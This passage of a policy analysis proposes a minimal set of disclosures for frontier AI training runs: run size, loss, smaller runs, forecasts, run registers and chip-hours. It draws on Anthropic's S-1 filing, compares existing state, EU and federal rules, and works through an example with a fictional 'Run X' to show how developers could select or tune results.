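Employees may know things that don't appear on invoices, such as whether a run stopped early or whether somebody chose the four small runs after seeing the results of eight. A whistle-blower is therefore the most likely source of evidence that a scaling curve was based on selected runs. SB 53 would probably protect few of the staff who know such things, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a broader programme. It pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of what the government collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. An engineer could use it if a company had misled investors about its training, but the case would be weak if the only false number was in a system card that no investor relied on.

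### What a share offering puts on record

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company must publish before it sells shares to the US public, on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November. Its shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, the largest on record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that OpenAI filed confidentially but has put off its listing until 2027.

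The filing gives compute in dollars. Tom's Hardware puts compute and infrastructure spending at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. It estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its Claude models, up from $1.20 billion. Josh You's Epoch AI analysis, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone.

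This is good evidence on claim (c), whether developers are running short of money or chips. Anthropic has not run out of money for compute, but it tells investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". Its customers want more than its chips can serve, and training competes with them for those chips. Tom's Hardware added up the named deals and got $782–807 billion in future commitments. The amended filing has $895.4 billion, according to The Tech Portal, while Yeni Safak gives at least $417 billion in payments that Anthropic can't avoid. These totals cover different sets of contracts, just as legal definitions of training compute cover different sets of operations.

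The filing offers very little on claims (a) and (b). Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost between training, research and serving customers. It uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD but doesn't give each supplier's share or the power in gigawatts, so a reader can't convert dollars into operations. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, Run X would cost $432 million, or 7 per cent of the $5.93 billion half-year total. That total would look much the same whether Anthropic had doubled its largest run or skipped it. It also includes Claude's work inside the company, which may be growing quickly. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI does more and more of the work of building better AI.

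In the filing, revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. This mostly reflects sales, although it looks like a return to scale. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so when demand jumps, revenue rises while the compute bill hardly moves. The ratio would have risen whether or not the models' loss had followed its forecast. Yeni Safak reports a warning that advanced models may become harder to tell apart, but this is also ambiguous, because rivals could catch up while returns to scale stayed the same.

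### How much weight does a filing carry?

The SEC doesn't check whether a prospectus is true. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of it. Credibility comes from audits of the annual figures and from legal liability for false statements. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue over a material misstatement in the registration statement without proving intent to deceive. They can recover at most what they paid, up to the offer price. For about 980 million shares at $83, the theoretical maximum is $81.3 billion. California's maximum penalty for a false statement is $1 million, and an EU fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be roughly $1 billion, based on the $35 billion of revenue over twelve months that thezvi cites.

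A listed company's chief executive and finance chief must also certify its quarterly and annual reports, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. If a compute or loss figure in such a report mattered enough to investors to count as material, it would be the most trustworthy version an outsider could get without inspecting the records. A false statement that returns to scale were holding up would probably count as material, since Anthropic is spending tens of billions of dollars a year on that expectation.

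But securities law punishes misstatements more readily than omissions. A company that doesn't publish a model's loss generally commits no offence unless the omission makes something else it said misleading. US law also protects a listed company's forecasts from most private lawsuits if they carry meaningful warnings, except in an initial public offering. This protection would cover a loss forecast published before a training run, so investors would have little recourse if the company had deliberately set it high.

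## What is the smallest set of disclosures that would settle the question?

Someone has to check every figure a developer reports, so a short list is easier to enforce. Eight fields would be enough. They include the seven quantities needed to compare a run with its scaling law, some of them combined, and the extra figures for claims (b) and (c).

| Field | Unit and precision | When | Recipient | Check | Essential for |
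|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Run size | Active parameters, tokens processed and pretraining FLOP, two significant figures; shares of repeated, synthetic and non-text tokens | Planned figures before the run, actual ones after | Regulator in full; public as ratios between runs | FLOP ÷ (parameters × tokens) is 6 to 6.5 | (a), (c) |
| 2. Loss | Bits per byte on the sealed text, four decimals, by domain | End of pretraining | Public | Testing institute reruns the fingerprinted base model | (a), (b) |
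| 3. Three smaller runs | Fields 1 and 2 for each, and the number of settings tried | Before the run | Public, with compute as a fraction of the large run's | Reader refits the law | (a) |
| 4. Forecast | Expected loss and error range, four decimals | Before the run | Public fingerprint before, contents after | Date of the fingerprint; reader's own fit | (a) |
| 5. Run register | One line for each pretraining run with at least a hundredth of the large run's compute: start, changes, outcome | Before and during each run | Regulator in full; public gets a count | Chip-hours that no entry explains | (a), (c) |
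| 6. Later compute | FLOP for each post-training stage and for synthetic data, two significant figures; any parent model | At release | Regulator in full; public as a share of pretraining | Chip-hours for each stage | (b) |
| 7. Scores | Old and new model on the same unpublished tasks, at the same compute per task, with error range | At release | Public | Institute reruns a sample | (b) |
| 8. Chip-hours | Company total, split into final runs, other research and serving users, two significant figures | Every quarter | Regulator in full; public as shares | Supplier invoices and electricity use | (c) |

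The public can test claim (a) without the absolute compute figure, because multiplying every run's compute by the same factor changes only the constant *A* in the scaling law. A reader can therefore work with runs described only as a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the large run's compute. Rivals would learn how steeply the developer's loss falls with compute, but not how many operations the developer needed.

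Loss needs four decimal places because converting nats per token to bits per byte makes the numbers about three times smaller. The set also has three smaller runs instead of the four recommended earlier, so the large run has to serve as the first test of the scaling law. A fourth smaller run would be the best addition.

### What current reports leave out

*The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, found that 29 gave the number of pretraining tokens and 12 gave the compute. Only two described the data mixture well enough for someone else to rebuild it, although the reviewers often disagreed on that item. The minimum set omits the mixture because it is the hardest item to obtain and smaller runs on the same mixture serve the same purpose for claim (a).

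A number is much less useful without a stated method. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied 24 of the Foundation Model Transparency Index's indicators to 41 model releases and credited only two with disclosing the compute of the final training run. Some of the other reports gave chip-hours or a compute budget but didn't explain the method or separate out pretraining. Disclosure also lapses between generations. Across 24 pairs of successive releases, Islam and Zaman counted 28 indicators gained and 38 lost, so each filing should repeat the previous model's figures.

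For claim (b), compute and capability figures rarely exist for the same model. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined 62 selected systems and found only seven with both a compute estimate and a task horizon from METR. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate but no horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. Horizons also depend on the test version. When METR revised its tests, a doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponded to roughly a 2.3-fold rise on the new one, though Costa had only seven systems to compare. Field 7 therefore requires the old and new models to be run on the same test.

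Field 6 should also cover synthetic data that a developer published to avoid counting it. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) suggest that regulators count any resource the developer released within, for example, six months before it began developing the model.

### Run X's filing

The fictional developer of Run X files the figures below. The losses follow the 2022 formula, converted at 4.4 bytes per token.

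| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Share of Run X's compute | Settings tried | Loss, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 47 billion | 0.95 trillion | 1/1,000 | 64 | 0.6450 |
| Medium | 150 billion | 3.0 trillion | 1/100 | 4 | 0.6185 |
| Large | 470 billion | 9.5 trillion | 1/10 | 1 | 0.5997 |
| Run X | 1.5 trillion | 30 trillion | 1 | 1 | Forecast: 0.5864 ± 0.005 |

The rest of the filing would read:

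- **Run size.** 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP for pretraining, all parameters active, 10 per cent of tokens repeated, 5 per cent synthetic, no images.
- **Run register.** One abandoned first attempt at Run X (0.6 × 10^26 FLOP) and 12 experiments above the size limit.
- **Later compute.** Fine-tuning 0.1, reinforcement learning 0.4, synthetic data 0.4 and reward models 0.1, all × 10^26 FLOP. No parent model.
- **Scores.** 61 per cent on 500 unpublished tasks, against 48 per cent for the previous model, each plus or minus 4 points.
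- **Chip-hours.** 900 million over two quarters: 24 per cent on Run X, 32 per cent on other research and training, 44 per cent on serving users.

Readers can reproduce the forecast with a calculator, because under the one-variable law the gain from each tenfold step is a fixed fraction of the one before. The first step lowered the loss by 0.0265 and the second by 0.0188, or 0.71 times as much. The third should therefore lower it by

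0.0188 × 0.71 ≈ 0.0133

which takes the loss from 0.5997 to 0.5864.

The error range has two sources. The first is random variation in the smaller runs, which the forecast roughly triples by extending the trend a full step beyond the data. If runs that differ only in their random starts have losses with a standard deviation of 0.0005, the forecast has a standard deviation of about 0.0015, and a range of two standard deviations either way is about ±0.003. The second is error in the formula. The best formula in the tests by Videau and colleagues missed by 0.6 per cent of total loss on average, or about 0.0035 here. Together these give roughly ±0.005. A developer could claim a range this narrow only if its past forecasts had been about that accurate.

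### Three possible results

The first check is whether the forecast could have detected a slowdown. The three smaller runs imply a loss floor of about 0.554, so about 0.046 of the large run's loss is reducible. If the exponent halved for the last tenfold step, Run X would end at about 0.5925. The top of the forecast range has to be below that figure for the forecast to detect such a slowdown.

| Result | Stated range | Measured loss | Gain from the last tenfold step | Verdict |
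|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5814 to 0.5914 | 0.5878 | 0.0119 | On trend |
| 2 | 0.5814 to 0.5914 | 0.5962 | 0.0035 | Clearly below trend |
| 3 | 0.5794 to 0.5934 | 0.5920 | 0.0077 | Ambiguous |

In the first case, the loss falls inside a range narrow enough to exclude a halved exponent, so the reader concludes that the law still holds. Someone might still be disappointed that ten times the compute reduced total loss by only 2 per cent, but the forecast was for a reduction of about that size.

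The second result is 1.7 per cent worse than forecast, well outside the forecast range. Before calling it a slowdown, the reader checks that Run X processed its planned 30 trillion tokens, that the register shows no interruption or change of data, and that the loss is high in most domains. If all three hold, either returns to scale fell for this recipe or this run went unusually badly. If the next model missed its forecast by a similar amount, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation.

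In the third case, the developer used a simpler law with an average error of 1 per cent. That widened the range to ±0.007, so it includes both the forecast and the loss expected if the exponent were halved. Readers can't draw a conclusion unless the measured loss falls outside the range.

An "on trend" verdict does not rule out a mild slowdown. An exponent of 0.12 for the last step would give a loss of about 0.5886, which is also inside the first range. If forecast errors were independent across models, it would take about five models to tell such a slowdown from chance.

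No comparable forecast exists for claim (b). Readers would have to compare several filings to see whether equal reductions in loss bring smaller and smaller gains on the same tasks, while allowing for changes in later compute. For claim (c), a rising share of repeated text would suggest that data was running short. A falling share of chip-hours for final runs would be weaker evidence, because a developer might choose to devote more compute to reinforcement learning.

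### The set beside existing duties

In the table below, "partial" means that a duty covers only part of the field or requires less precision. The California column includes AB 2013, the state's law on training data, and the EU column includes the notification for the largest models.

| Field | EU form and notification | California | New York | Illinois | Former federal rule | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
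|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Run size | Partial | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| 2. Loss | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| 3. Smaller runs | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| 4. Forecast | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| 5. Run register | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent |
| 6. Later compute | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
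| 7. Scores | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 8. Chip-hours | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent |
| Could officials add fields without a new law? | Yes | No | Arguably | In the yearly statement | Yes, in survey questions | In verifiers' reports |

No regime fully supplies any of the eight fields, and none requires disclosure of a loss value. Every regime gets partial credit for the scores field because it covers some test results, mostly from tests for dangerous abilities. Those tests rarely compare the old and new models under equal conditions.

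The smallest useful addition for claim (a) is nine public numbers: the relative compute of the three smaller runs, four losses, the forecast and its error range. The EU is closest to having the rest. Its notification already covers planned compute and is due around the start of training, so the Commission could add fields 3 and 4 there. It could then split the form's single compute total by stage and ask for tokens processed. But outsiders would see the nine numbers only if developers published them, because the documentation is confidential.

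State reports, by contrast, are public but lack the figures. The short amendment proposed earlier for SB 53 would cover the large run, but legislators would need to add the smaller runs. New York and Illinois could collect the forecast in the statements that large developers file before developing a model.

Congress could add the nine numbers to the FRONTIER Act's transparency report and let the independent verifiers see the absolute figures. However, the Act's text (U.S. Congress) allows a developer that deploys a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons to postpone the public report if it sends the report to Commerce on time.

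As first written, the bill could also have blocked state additions. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the bill's limits on state law were aimed at statutes like those of California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revision that would preserve state laws that are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text was not yet public at the end of the month. A state that required disclosure of a loss figure might still have to show that the requirement protects people.

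### A disclosure design for a different question

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes disclosures about models that developers use inside their own companies for sensitive work, such as writing training code or generating training data. The disclosures are meant to help governments and the public judge whether this use is safe. The proposed questions cover the models' capabilities, how staff use them, the safeguards and the company's internal rules.

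They recommend starting with four questions that they think bring large benefits at little cost or risk to companies:

- Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and how would it respond?
- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models?
- What safeguards are in place?
- What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

Only the last one requires a numerical answer. Written answers are useful to a regulator who wants to know whether a company has thought about a risk, but researchers can't use them to fit a scaling law.

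The timing differs for a similar reason. Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly, because companies keep modifying these models and there is no single natural time to report. The natural time to report a scaling forecast is just before the run. The quarterly schedule suits chip-hours better, and developers already send California quarterly summaries of risk from internal use.

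Both designs cover compute. Charnock and colleagues would ask what proportion of internal inference runs on these models, averaged over the previous month. They worry that such figures could reveal a new pretraining run long before release or push competitors to speed up, so they suggest publishing normalised figures and sending the details to regulators or outside evaluators. The minimum set uses ratios for the same reason.

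If Run X's loss came in far below its forecast, their questions could also help explain why, for example by asking whether AI systems had improved the training method during the run. The eight fields can't do this. But Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders may be unable to verify the answers. They argue that developers have little incentive to mislead, partly because regulators could later hold the written record against them. This argument is less reassuring for scaling figures, which could influence how much investors pay for a company.

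### Could developers tune their runs to the test?

Once a loss figure matters to investors or regulators, developers have a reason to improve the figure itself. Casper and colleagues discuss the same problem for compute counts and quote Jón Danielsson: "Any statistical relationship will break down when used for policy purposes."

Sealing the test text prevents a developer from training on it, but the published list of domains would let the developer choose training text that resembles those domains. If this lowers the loss by 3 per cent at every size, the forecast also falls by 3 per cent, from 0.5864 to 0.5688, and a run that would have been on trend still is. Claim (a) is therefore fairly safe, because the test compares a run only with smaller runs of the same recipe.

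Comparisons between generations are much less reliable. A 3 per cent reduction in loss is more than Run X's developer expects from ten times the compute, so a company could pass off a change of data as a generation of scaling. The testing body could keep one or two domains secret until after each test and report them separately. If the loss fell much further on the announced domains than on the secret ones, readers would suspect that the company had tuned its model for the announced ones. The main drawback is probably that every test would need extra unpublished text.

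A developer could also tune only the large run, for example by adding test-like text in the final weeks of training. It would have to leave this out of the register. An inspector who saw the loss curve might notice a sudden drop in loss, but would probably miss small, gradual changes.

### Do recipes change too fast for like-for-like runs?

The set requires a common recipe only for the four runs in one filing. This matters because developers rarely train two generations the same way, so critics can reasonably doubt that a clean scaling curve exists. The largest of the smaller runs would take nine days on all of Run X's chips. With the settings tried in the example, the three smaller sizes would together use about 20 per cent of Run X's compute. That is a lot, but it is little more than a quarter of what this developer already uses for other experiments, many of which probably serve the same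 purpose. Thorough tuning would use more, since Lourie and colleagues needed 256 combinations of settings to get an accurate law, and trying that many at the smallest size would add another 19 per cent of Run X's compute.

Sometimes the recipe changes after the forecast. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) sets a precedent for disclosing such changes. The researchers wrote the protocol for their reanalysis of public training losses before reading any losses, then amended it six times, including four times after seeing results. They published each amendment with the result that preceded it, so readers could judge whether the results had influenced the rules. Run X's developer could log changes in the same way and repeat its two smallest runs with the new recipe, which would take 1.1 per cent of Run X's compute.

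Forecasts also depend on covering different ratios of tokens to parameters, as the paper's title suggests. All four of Run X's runs have 20 tokens per parameter. If Run X stopped early and ended with 12, the smaller runs would be little help in predicting its results. Two more runs of the smallest size at other ratios would help and take almost no extra compute.

The objection is harder to answer for trends across generations. Readers could compare the exponents from successive filings, but with this much random variation each exponent would be uncertain by about a third, so only a large change would stand out.

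### What about failed runs that nobody reports?

If a developer files only its successful runs, the public record will make scaling look more reliable than it is. Suppose the first attempt at Run X had ended off trend at 0.5962 and the developer had retrained with a set-up that happened to work better. Its filing would show only the second, on-trend attempt.

Casper and colleagues want regulators to count all the compute a project uses, including compute for versions the developer discarded. Otherwise, they argue, developers will move work into whatever category the rules exempt. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs below $6 million without counting the stronger model that helped to train it. They propose an itemised, auditable report in which the developer justifies its estimates and exclusions. For a scaling curve, the record must include abandoned runs, but their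 compute should not be added to the final run's total.

The register does this with little administrative work. The developer's other experiments together took 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP, which is enough for at most 74 runs above the size limit. Developers would object more to revealing that a flagship run had failed, so the public would see only a count and an institute would see the details.

Disclosing chip-hours would make a large omission detectable. A hidden second attempt at Run X would take 216 million chip-hours, nearly a quarter of the company's reported total. A hidden run a tenth of that size would take 2.4 per cent of the total and could easily go unnoticed among other experiments.

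Small runs therefore remain the weak point. A developer that made four attempts at each size and reported whichever results raised the forecast most could lift it by about 0.0025, roughly two-fifths of the gap between the forecast and the forecast with a halved exponent. Requiring developers to use the lowest loss at each size would remove the legitimate room for choice, but a company could still leave attempts out. Until someone can reliably sample what chips are doing, employees are the people most likely to reveal such omissions.
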